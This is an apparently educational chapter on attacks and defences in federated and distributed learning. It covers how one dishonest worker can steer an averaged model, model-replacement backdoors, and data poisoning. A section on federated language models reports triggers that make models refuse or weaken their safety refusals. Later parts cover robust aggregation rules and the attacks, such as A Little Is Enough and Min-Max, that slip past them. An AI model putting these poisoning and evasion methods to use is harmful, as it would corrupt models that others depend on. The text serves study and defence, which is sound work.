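If the server averages the updates it receives, a single dishonest worker can change the result to almost anything. A flipped bit can accidentally ruin an average by making one number enormous. A dishonest worker can choose the number, so it can also change the model in ways that are much harder to notice.

### One update can set the average

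Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved how little protection averaging gives. Their lemma covers every linear aggregation rule, meaning any formula that multiplies each update by a weight and adds up the results:

F = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the updates from the n workers, and λ₁ to λₙ are their weights. Every weight is 1/n in a plain average, while a client's weight in federated averaging depends on how many examples it has. According to the lemma, if no weight is zero, a single Byzantine worker that knows the other updates can make F equal any vector U it chooses.

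The proof takes one line of algebra. Let the attacker be worker n, and let H be the weighted sum of everyone else's updates. The server then computes

F = H + λₙvₙ

The attacker sends vₙ = (U − H) / λₙ, which is possible because λₙ is not zero. The server multiplies this by λₙ to get U − H, then adds H to get U.

For example, suppose ten workers have equal weight and the model has one parameter. The nine honest workers send updates that average 1 and therefore add up to 9. The tenth wants an average of −1, which requires a total of −10, so it sends −19:

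(9 − 19) / 10 = −1

The model moves as far as the honest updates would have moved it, but in the opposite direction. If the model has a million parameters, the attacker repeats the calculation for each one.

An update of −19 would look odd among updates close to 1, but a federated client can get the same result with a smaller one if it lies about how much data it has. If the nine honest clients hold 100 examples each and the attacker claims to hold 9,100, it gets 91 per cent of the weight, and an update of about −1.2 is enough. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for attacks on federated learning, gives every client the same weight.

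The server could stop the attack by setting the dishonest worker's weight to zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, it would first have to identify that worker.

### When the attacker has to guess

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that Byzantine workers know everyone else's updates. The owner of a phone in a federated round does not know them and would have to estimate H. Any error in the estimate carries over into the new average. If the attacker in the example sends −19 but the honest updates average 1.5, the new average is −0.55 instead of −1.

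This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. If the attacker sends −1,000, the average is about −99, and the other nine workers' ordinary updates do little to offset it. An attacker who wants to make a precise change needs a better estimate of those updates.

A dishonest worker can wait until the model is nearly finished. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that honest updates mostly cancel out by then, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero.

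Another is to assume that the other clients' updates will be the same as last time. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested this with an attacker who wanted a clothing classifier to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. In the second round, the model's confidence in the wrong label was 82 per cent with the estimate and 63 per cent without it. By the fourth round the estimate made almost no difference, because the attack reached 99 per cent without it. The attacker had to use the estimate as the starting point for its own training. Subtracting the estimated updates, as the lemma's formula suggests, made the attack less successful and interfered with the model's training.

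The attacker can also cancel the other updates one round late, when it can calculate their sum instead of guessing it. Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, call a client that does this a dictator. Suppose the average in round one was 1, and the attacker's own update was also 1. When the server broadcasts the new model, the attacker sees that the parameter has moved by 1, so the ten updates must have added up to 10, and the other nine to 9. In round two, the attacker subtracts 9 from whatever it wants to contribute, which removes everything the others added in round one. The others' new updates still go in, but the attacker removes those in round three. When training ends, the honest clients have influenced the model only through their last updates.

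To use this method, the attacker must know the server's learning rate, which it can work out after one round. Alipour and Amiri also assume that every client takes part in every round and computes one gradient at a time, which could be true of five hospitals but is not true of phones.

### Ruining the model or planting a backdoor

An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, while a targeted attack changes its behaviour on only a few inputs. The usual example of the second kind is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger might be a small pattern of pixels, a phrase, or a natural feature such as the colour of a car.

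The lemma shows that a single worker can ruin an averaged model, but weaker attacks can do much less damage. In an experiment in *FedLNS* (2026), corrupted training targets from 40 per cent of the clients raised a federated language model's perplexity by 28 per cent under plain averaging. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. But even with the proposed defence and no attackers, perplexity was about 1,247, far worse than that of a usable language model.

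The two aims can overlap. An attacker may want to damage the model for everyone except a few clients, or may choose a trigger that occurs in nearly every input. An attacker who weakens a chatbot's refusal to answer dangerous questions damages one general ability and leaves most others intact.

### What the attacker can do

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, classifies attackers partly by whether they can collude, how often they take part, whether they can adapt and how much of the model they can see. These characteristics are different in a data centre, where a dishonest worker would usually be a machine that an intruder or employee had tampered with.

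Clients that collude can split a conspicuous update into smaller ones. If four of the ten workers in the earlier example cooperate, the six honest updates add up to 6, and each attacker needs to send only −4 to bring the average to −1. In cross-device learning, one person may be able to register many fake clients (a Sybil attack). A data-centre operator decides which machines belong to the cluster, so an outsider cannot simply add some. But the machines usually run the same software, so an intruder who can alter it may control many workers at once.

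One attacker who takes part repeatedly can do nearly as much as several who take part once. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026), Lian, Zeng and Wang re-examined an earlier report that a backdoor was stronger when four clients each trained on a piece of the trigger than when one client trained on all of it. The earlier comparison had changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. When every attacker had the complete trigger, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the experiment. Splitting the trigger mattered much less. In one setting, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers who sent one each.

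A phone takes part in far fewer training rounds than a hospital, which limits the damage it can do, because honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) gives this as a reason why a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear. A compromised worker in a data centre takes part in every step, but the operator can check its results by recomputing them and can remove the worker.

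A client that participates repeatedly can also adapt its attack, which someone who plants bad data before training cannot do. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker that does not know how much to scale its update. It can start with a small scaling factor, test the next model for the backdoor, and send a larger update if the backdoor is too weak.

Finally, a federated client has access to the model's parameters because it needs them to train. A phone chosen once in a thousand rounds has an old copy, while a hospital always has the latest. A data-centre worker also has access to the parameters, or at least to those it is training, but the people who supply the data centre's training text usually don't.

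### Forged updates and corrupted data

In update poisoning, the attacker forges the update itself. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for example by mislabelling pictures, and the client then computes its update correctly from that data.

Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, because a forger could send the same vector that training on corrupted data produces. A defence that works against every possible update therefore also works against corrupted data. A defence that works against corrupted data does not necessarily work against every update, because some vectors may be impossible to produce by training on any data.

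The digit classifier from the previous section shows the difference. Its score is w × (x − 0.5), where x is the darkness of the central pixel and lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0, healthy phones send a gradient of −0.8. Someone who can choose any pixel value and either label, but has to compute the gradient correctly, can send at most +1. With nine healthy phones, the average is then

(9 × (−0.8) + 1) / 10 = −0.62

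so the model still moves in the right direction, though more slowly. A forger could send 15.2 and turn the average into +0.8.

Data poisoning is a weaker attack than forging an update, but more people can do it. Forging an update requires control of a client's software or the ability to tamper with the message on its way to the server, while an attacker may be able to poison the data just by publishing a file that honest clients later download. Strangers can also poison the data of a data centre that trains on text from the web, but they cannot send it a gradient.

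### The first backdoor experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a single client could plant a backdoor in a single round, using a method they called model replacement. The attacker trains a copy of the model on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples until it does well on both, then scales up the difference between this copy and the current model so that it survives averaging.

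Suppose a parameter is 1.5 in the current model and 1.7 in the attacker's copy, and the server adds one hundredth of each client's update. The attacker multiplies the difference of 0.2 by 100 and sends 20. The server adds one hundredth of 20, which brings the parameter to 1.7. If the honest updates nearly cancel out, as they do late in training, the new model is almost identical to the attacker's copy.

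The first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, divided among 100 clients. The server chose ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. After one scaled update from one attacker, the model classified the targeted cars as birds almost 100 per cent of the time. The success rate then gradually fell, while accuracy on other images was unaffected. Training on backdoor images without scaling the update did not plant the backdoor in one round.

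The second test used posts from 83,293 Reddit users to train a model that predicts the next word. One of the attacker's aims was to make it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". By controlling just eight users and forging their updates, the attacker achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more users, though the paper's estimates differ, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5 per cent (about 2,100) in the results.

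Bhagoji and colleagues trained a classifier on 60,000 pictures of clothes using ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker trained the model to classify one chosen sandal as a sneaker and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After three rounds, the shared model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other clothes well. When the attacker instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its data and did not scale the update, the attack failed completely because averaging with nine honest clients diluted the update. In earlier work on centralised training, about 50 poisoned examples had been enough.

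Each group criticised the other's method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that the sandal attack makes the model forget quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues replied that model replacement does not work before the model has converged. The Reddit experiments partly support that reply, because backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, while those planted near the end of training tended to last.

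### Backdoors under standard conditions

Later researchers often used different numbers of attackers, datasets and rules for choosing clients, which made their results hard to compare. Dao and colleagues reran the main attacks under the same conditions. They also found mistakes in published code. The code for A3FL, a well-known attack, used pixel values that no real image could contain, and the attack became much less effective once they corrected this.

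Model replacement still works against plain averaging. With a fixed pattern of pixels as the trigger, it succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 per cent on handwritten characters. However, the scaled updates are very large, so they are easier to filter out if the server can see them.

Dao and colleagues also tested attackers who sent unscaled updates whenever the server chose them. The attackers controlled 10 per cent of clients and could act for 300 rounds. The table shows how often the trigger worked under plain averaging at the end of that period, and for how many of the next 300 rounds it kept working more than half the time.

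| Trigger | Photographs: success | Photographs: rounds it lasted | Handwriting: success | Handwriting: rounds it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare, unusual images | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

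Without scaling, the result depends heavily on the trigger and the data. The strongest attacks, A3FL and IBA, use the current model to search for a pattern that it already associates with the target category. Such a pattern could fool the photograph classifier up to 60 per cent of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. Part of the success in the last two rows therefore comes from an existing weakness in the model and would be possible without dishonest workers.

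### Backdoors in federated language models

Companies can adapt a large language model to their combined data by fine-tuning it together, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Clients usually train only a small set of added parameters to save time and memory. The main risks are that the model may learn to refuse harmless requests, insert an attacker's text into its answers, or comply with dangerous requests.

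Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The attackers multiplied their updates by only 1.2. One aim was to make the model refuse a request whenever a trigger appeared. Under plain averaging, five different kinds of trigger produced these refusal rates:

| Model | With the trigger | Without it |
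|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 40–91% | 0–1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 36–85% | 0–1% |
| Mistral | 21–41% | 0–4% |

The attackers also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, but the trigger made little difference. LLaMA2 complied 43 to 57 per cent of the time with the trigger and 40 to 47 per cent without it. When Chen and colleagues filtered out suspicious updates, the rate without the trigger fell to 1 per cent or less. The attackers had evidently weakened the model's refusals in general instead of planting a backdoor. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in a newer model, Llama 3.1, when 20 per cent of the clients were malicious.

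A language model can also acquire a backdoor when every client is honest and follows the training procedure correctly. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, scattered poisoned examples among the data of ten such clients, as could happen if they had all downloaded the same contaminated dataset. The trigger was either a rare string such as "tq" or the ordinary word "Firstly". The backdoor worked 93 to more than 99 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned. With 2 per cent poisoned, it still worked more than 70 per cent of the time, and accuracy on normal questions barely changed.

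The number of affected clients probably explains much of the difference between this result and the sandal experiment, in which data poisoning failed completely, although the tasks and models also differed. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of one client's examples, the backdoor worked less than 1 per cent of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60 per cent of the time. Those four clients had poisoned 4 per cent of all the data between them, but 2 per cent spread evenly over all ten clients had a greater effect. Averaging dilutes a change less when more clients make it, and preserves it when they all do.

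### Why accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Engineers normally judge a model by its accuracy on examples it was not trained on. A backdoor affects so few of these that the accuracy hardly changes. CIFAR-10 has 30 green cars among its 50,000 training images. A test set of 10,000 images with the same proportion would contain six. If the model classified all six as birds, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.06 percentage points, less than it may vary from one round to the next. If the trigger is a pattern that no test image contains, the accuracy need not fall at all.

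The attacker also has a reason to keep the model accurate, since nobody would use a bad one, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues mixed normal images into the attacker's training data. When they planted ten backdoors in the word-prediction model at once, its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. Large networks have enough capacity to learn extra behaviours without losing the ones their developers test.

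Honest clients who test the model on their own data may miss a planted error, because they may have no examples with the trigger. Bhagoji and colleagues tried several methods that highlight the parts of an image a network uses to make its decision. The highlighted images looked almost the same for the model with the planted error and for a normal one.

When Lian and colleagues trained models on separate pieces of a trigger, the most effective piece alone typically worked 86 per cent as often as the complete trigger. A repair that disabled only the complete trigger could leave the pieces working, and even someone who knew the attacker's complete trigger might miss them if they tested only for that.

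A data-centre operator has the same difficulty with a finished model, but can search the training data. Anyone who looks at thirty pictures of green cars labelled as birds can easily see that the labels are wrong. In federated learning, those pictures are on the attacker's device, where the operator cannot search for them.

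## How much protection does a robust aggregation rule give?

One dishonest worker can control an average because nothing limits how far a single update can pull it. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a formula that limits each update's influence. The simplest rules use only the updates, and the server must be able to see each one individually. These rules work best when honest clients hold similar data and so send similar updates.

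### Five updates, one of them bad

Suppose five workers send these updates for a single parameter: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −19. The last worker is dishonest, and the other four average 1.0. A plain average of all five gives −3.0, so the model moves the wrong way.

The coordinate-wise median looks at each parameter separately, sorts the values that the workers sent and takes the middle one, here 1.0.

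The trimmed mean also looks at each parameter separately. It sorts the values, throws away the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the other n − 2f. With f = 1 it drops −19 and 1.1 and gives

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.97

This is slightly too low, because the rule has discarded an honest value along with the bad one.

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point y with the smallest total distance to all of them:

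‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.0, but with more parameters it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

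Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks one of the updates it receives. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f nearest updates (counting itself), then picks the one with the lowest score. In the example, each 1.0 scores 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.06 and −19 scores about 1,196, so Krum picks 1.0. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it averages the four honest updates and gets exactly 1.0.

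Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than some limit C, without changing its direction, and then takes the average:

clipped x = x × min(1, C / ‖x‖)

With C = 1.1, the −19 becomes −1.1 and the average is 0.58. The attacker still pulls the result down, but by no more than an honest worker could. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2026) that clipping needs no extra communication and is already common in federated systems.

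The table compares the rules for n workers and a model with d parameters. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the amount of computation needed for each of the four robust rules other than clipping.

| Rule | Result | Server's work grows with | Must be set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.0 | dn | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | dn | Nothing |
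| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | dn log n | f |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | dn + d/ε², for an approximation with error ε | ε |
| Krum | 1.0 | dn² | f |
| Norm clipping | 0.58 | dn | C |

Krum is the slowest in rounds with many workers because it compares every pair of updates. It compares 4,950 pairs for 100 workers and about 50 million for 10,000.

The server's operator has to guess f, and a guess that is too low can leave a bad update in the average. If three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two others send −19, a trimmed mean with f set to 1 removes the 1.1 and only one −19. The remaining three updates average −5.7. A guess that is too high is safer but needlessly discards honest updates.

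### What the guarantee says

Allouah and colleagues proposed the definition of robustness that many later papers use. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S containing n − f of them,

‖F − average of S‖² ≤ κ × variance of S

The variance is the average squared distance between the group's updates and their average. The server does not know which n − f workers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every possible group of that size. A smaller κ (kappa) gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee is weak when honest updates are scattered, but if they are all identical, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that update.

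A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 5 also satisfies it with κ = 6, so a published κ may be large only because someone's proof was loose. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define a single number for each rule, κ*, which is the smallest κ that works:

κ* = the largest possible value of ‖F − average of S‖² / variance of S

They used it to prove for the first time that Multi-Krum is robust, although engineers had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. Nobody has calculated κ* exactly for the common rules, but the two papers give upper and lower limits. The next table gives these limits for 100 workers, 10 of them bad. The last column shows the square root of the upper limit, which is the greatest possible distance between the rule's output and the honest average, measured in standard deviations of the honest updates.

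| Rule | κ* is between | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 and 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.5 and 2.62 | 1.62 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1 and 5.06 | 2.25 |
| Krum | 1.20 and 6.56 | 2.56 |
| Plain average | No limit | No limit |

In the worst case, the trimmed mean is better than the median or Krum. It may or may not be better than Multi-Krum, because their ranges overlap.

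Krum compares whole updates by distance, so it can miss a large change to one parameter in a model with many. Suppose the honest values for each of a million parameters have a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical honest update is then √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 from the honest average, and two honest updates are typically about 14 apart. An attacker can send the honest average with 10 added to one parameter, and this forgery is also about 14 from every honest update. Krum can't distinguish it from an honest update by distance, even though one parameter is off by 1,000 times its standard deviation. The median and trimmed mean would filter out the extreme value, because they treat each parameter separately. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault showed this weakness of distance-based rules in 2018 and proposed Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then combines them one parameter at a time.

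### Why no rule survives a dishonest half

Suppose three of six workers send 0 and the other three send 1. Honest workers here agree exactly, so a robust rule has to return 0 if the first three are honest and 1 if the other three are. The server receives the same six numbers either way, so no rule can be right in both cases. The argument also works when more than half the workers are dishonest, because they can still make it look as if there are two disagreeing groups, either of which could be the honest one.

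A similar argument shows that some error is unavoidable even with an honest majority. Suppose four workers send 0, one sends 1, and one of the five is dishonest. If the liar sent the 1, the rule must return exactly 0. But the liar may be one of those who sent 0, and then the honest average is 0.25 and the rule has missed it. In general, κ* can never be less than

f / (n − 2f)

For 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 when 10 are bad, 2 when 40 are bad and 24.5 when 49 are bad.

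A data-centre operator, unlike a federated server, can avoid this error by having three machines repeat the same calculation. If one gets it wrong, the other two still return identical results, so the median is correct.

The limit of one half applies to the workers in each round. A server that picks a few phones at a time can reach that limit by chance even if nearly all phones are honest. If 10 per cent of a large population is dishonest and the server picks 10 phones, the chance that at least five are dishonest is only 0.16 per cent, but the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 80 per cent. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) derived a sample size large enough to make this unlikely in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. By their formula, if 10 per cent of the population is dishonest, picking 25 phones per round gives a 99 per cent chance that honest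 phones are in the majority in all 1,000 rounds. If 40 per cent is dishonest, the server needs about 575 phones per round.

### Small lies that add up

An attacker who knows the rule can do better than sending −19 by sending a value that an honest worker might have sent, chosen to push the model in the wrong direction.

Late in training, honest updates mostly disagree about the direction and their average is small. Suppose five honest workers send −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.1, and two dishonest workers both send −0.3. Their update is identical to an honest one and less than two-thirds of a standard deviation below the honest average. These are the results:

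| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.10 |
| Plain average of all seven | −0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.17 |
| Median | −0.30 |
| Krum | −0.30 |

Every rule moves the parameter the wrong way, and the robust ones do worse than the plain average. Krum selects −0.3 because three workers sent it, which makes it appear central.

None of these results contradicts the guarantee. The standard deviation of the honest updates is 0.62, and with two bad workers out of seven, even the best possible rule may differ from the average honest update by 0.51. That error is five times the average itself, so no rule can be guaranteed to get the direction right.

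The effect of the lies also accumulates, because an attacker can push the same way every round, while honest workers' errors vary from round to round and tend to cancel out. If 100 rounds went like this one, the honest average would raise the parameter by 10 and the median would lower it by 30.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack of this kind. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, then shift every parameter from its mean by a small multiple of its standard deviation. In 2020, Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong published attacks tailored to particular aggregation rules.

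Allouah and colleagues tested an optimised version of the 2019 attack on a model that reads handwritten digits, with four dishonest workers out of 17. Accuracy peaked at 98 per cent without an attack. Under attack, it peaked at 92 per cent with the geometric median, 76 with the trimmed mean, 69 with the coordinate-wise median and 10 with Krum, which is no better than guessing. The workers held very different mixes of digits, so honest updates varied more and dishonest ones could deviate further without standing out. The attack also worked on a model trained on photographs that were divided fairly evenly among the workers. With only two dishonest workers out of 17, accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, again no better than guessing, under a version of the median that first averages updates in random groups.

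Two later attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, target rules that measure distances. In Min-Max, the attackers start from the honest average and move their update as far as they can in a harmful direction, while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the update's total distance to all the honest updates.

### Narrowing the honest spread with momentum

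These attacks have less room if the honest updates are closer together. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2021 that each worker should send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest one:

new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × g

Here g is the worker's latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the worker keeps nine-tenths of its old average and adds one-tenth of the new gradient. This averaging partly cancels each worker's random batch-to-batch errors before the server combines the workers' results.

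If the errors are independent, momentum multiplies their variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). In the seven-worker example, β = 0.9 would reduce the standard deviation from 0.62 to 0.14 and the unavoidable error from 0.51 to 0.12, which is still slightly more than the honest average of 0.1. With β = 0.99, the unavoidable error falls to 0.04, and a good enough rule can guarantee the correct direction. However, a long average includes gradients from older versions of the model, so the learning rate has to be small enough that the model does not change much over the averaging period.

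Allouah and colleagues proved that when clients have similar data and training uses momentum with a robust aggregation rule, the error caused by random batches shrinks towards zero as training continues. Lasting differences between clients leave a permanent error that momentum cannot remove.

Momentum suits hospitals better than phones, because a worker has to take part repeatedly to build up a useful average. A phone that joins once or twice can instead take more local steps, so that its update averages the noise of several gradients. Allouah and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that this also reduces the damage, provided the steps are small enough.

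### Letting the server learn the weights

Most robust rules either keep an update or reject it, and give equal weight to those they keep. Parsa and colleagues instead learn the weights along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, looks for weights that give the combined model a low loss, subject to three conditions: the weights add up to 1, none exceeds a set maximum, and only a set number of clients may have any weight.

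Each training step takes two exchanges with the clients. In the first, the server collects gradients and uses the clients' current weights to combine them into a trial model. In the second, it sends this model to the clients, who report its loss on their own data and a new gradient. The server then raises the weights of clients whose gradients helped, lowers the others, sets the smallest weights to zero, and makes the real update.

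Dishonest clients can misreport the loss as well as the gradient, so the method still needs an honest majority. The proof requires n to be at least 2f + 2. It also assumes that no dishonest update is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce approximately by clipping long updates.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 simulated clients, up to 40 per cent of them malicious. In one test on small photographs, where the malicious clients trained on false labels, FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.2 for Bulyan, the best of the other defences. When the attackers reversed their gradients and the data was more uneven, the lead was smaller, at 59.4 per cent against 56.2. FedLAW did about as well as the strongest alternatives against *A Little Is Enough*. The learned weights therefore help most against attacks that are easy to distinguish from honest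 training.

### Checking updates against trusted data

The one-half limit applies when the server has no information except what the workers send. A server with some reliable data of its own can use that data to test an update directly, regardless of how many workers send similar ones.

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong proposed in 2021, is a well-known rule of this kind. In each round, the server trains on a small checked dataset as if it were a client, which gives it a reference update r. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe how FLTrust scores a client's update x:

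trust = max(0, cos(x, r))

The cosine is 1 if x and r point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of r and averages them, weighted by trust. If r = 1.0 in the first example, the four honest updates each have a trust of 1, the update of −19 has a trust of 0, and the result is 1.0.

Xiao and colleagues object that FLTrust discards an honest client whose unusual data happens to point away from r. Their own rule, BR-DRAG, turns each update towards the reference instead:

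v = (1 − λ) × (‖r‖ / ‖x‖) × x + λ × r, where λ = c × (1 − cos(x, r))

They set c to 0.5, so an update in the same direction as r keeps its direction, and one in exactly the opposite direction becomes r. In their tests, 40 workers trained an image classifier and 30 per cent of them reversed their updates. BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust at two levels of unevenness in the data. It also kept learning when 60 per cent of the workers were attacking, and under the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, which stopped the geometric median from training effectively.

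It is unclear how much of this success came from the honest workers. When most updates point away from r, BR-DRAG replaces much of their content with the server's own update. The server had 3,000 trusted images by default, at least twice as many as the average worker. Xiao and colleagues compared BR-DRAG with four other aggregation rules, but not with a model trained only on those 3,000 images.

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted data to test each update rather than to compute a reference. The server applies each update to the current model separately and measures how much the loss on its own data falls. For that round, it ignores updates that do not reduce the loss and weights the others in proportion to the improvement. Bant also carries over part of each worker's weight from the previous round, so that an honest worker does not lose all its influence because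 of one unlucky batch.

For example, suppose the server's loss is (w − 3)² and the parameter w is now 1, so the loss is 4. An update of 1.0 takes w to 2 and reduces the loss by 3. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 reduce it by 2.79 and 3.19, while −19 raises it by 437 and gets no weight. Without the carry-over, the weighted average is

(2.79 × 0.9 + 3 × 1.0 + 3 × 1.0 + 3.19 × 1.1) / 11.98 = 1.003

If four workers sent −19 and one sent 1.0, the median would be −19, but Bant would still return 1.0. Bant can tolerate a dishonest majority because the workers do not outvote one another. Molodtsov and colleagues proved that one honest worker is enough for training to make progress, provided the honest workers' data is similar. Some error remains, part of which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples in the server's dataset.

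The test of Bant used heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server had 100 recordings from a public collection. The table shows the model's F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A model that finds every case without a false alarm scores 1. Centred clipping is a form of norm clipping that limits an update's distance from a reference point instead of the update's length.

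| Rule | No attack | Three hospitals send random updates | Four send the honest average reversed and halved | Two use *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Bant did far better than the alternatives, though its score fell noticeably when four of the five hospitals were dishonest. FLTrust's failure in that test is surprising, because it would have given the reversed updates a trust score of zero if its reference had pointed in roughly the same direction as the honest average. The reference was probably poor, which suggests that a small public dataset may be good enough to test updates but not to compute one.

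Neither Bant nor BR-DRAG was tested against a backdoor. A backdoored update can also improve the model on ordinary data, and Bant would then reward the attacker for that improvement.

### A server with data of its own

Trusted data weakens the premise that the server has no data, but how much depends on where the data comes from. Xiao and colleagues suggest using examples the server's owner already has, or collecting a few with people's consent and checking them by hand. This leaves the clients' own records where they are. Some earlier methods required a representative sample of every client's data, which Molodtsov and colleagues say undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

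A public collection of heart recordings happens to exist, but some federated projects, such as Google's keyboard, have no good public substitute for their private data.

The trusted data also determines which updates count as good. When Xiao and colleagues removed three categories of image from the server's dataset, accuracy fell because the reference no longer reflected what clients had learned about those categories. Corrupting 5 per cent of the dataset reduced BR-DRAG's accuracy to about that of FLTrust with clean data. Someone therefore has to inspect the examples and keep them up to date, much as a data-centre operator would. An attacker who can tamper with the examples no longer needs to control any clients.

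## Can a server tell a bad client from an honest one with unusual data?

A server that sees only the clients' updates often cannot tell the two apart. A hospital with unusual patients may honestly send the same vector that a dishonest hospital could make up. Robust aggregation rules discount updates that are far from the others, whatever the reason, so honest clients with unusual data can lose influence along with the attackers.

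### Two explanations for the same five numbers

Suppose four clients send 0 and the fifth sends 10. If the fifth client is honest and has unusual data, the correct average is 2. If it is dishonest, the correct answer is the average of the other four, which is 0. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. An answer of 1 is wrong by 1 either way, and any other answer is wrong by more than 1 in one of the cases. Choosing an answer at random does no better on average.

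The unavoidable error grows with the difference between the clients. If the fifth client sends 100, the correct answer is 20 if that client is honest and 0 if it is not, so any answer the server picks could be wrong by at least 10. More rounds do not help, because an honest client with unusual data sends a similar update every time.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a limit on every training method. They measured heterogeneity by how far the honest clients' gradients are from their average:

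G² = average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over the honest clients

Here gᵢ is the gradient on all of client i's data, and g is the average of the honest gradients. For any training method, they proved, there are clients for which the final model still has

‖g‖² ≥ constant × (f/n) × G²

At the best possible model, g would be zero. The limit applies no matter how long training lasts or how many gradients the server collects. In the example, G² is 16 if all five clients are honest. Allowing for one bad client in five makes (f/n) × G² equal to 3.2. The unavoidable squared error is 1, so the constant multiplying (f/n) × G² in this example is a little under a third.

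### When an honest majority is not enough

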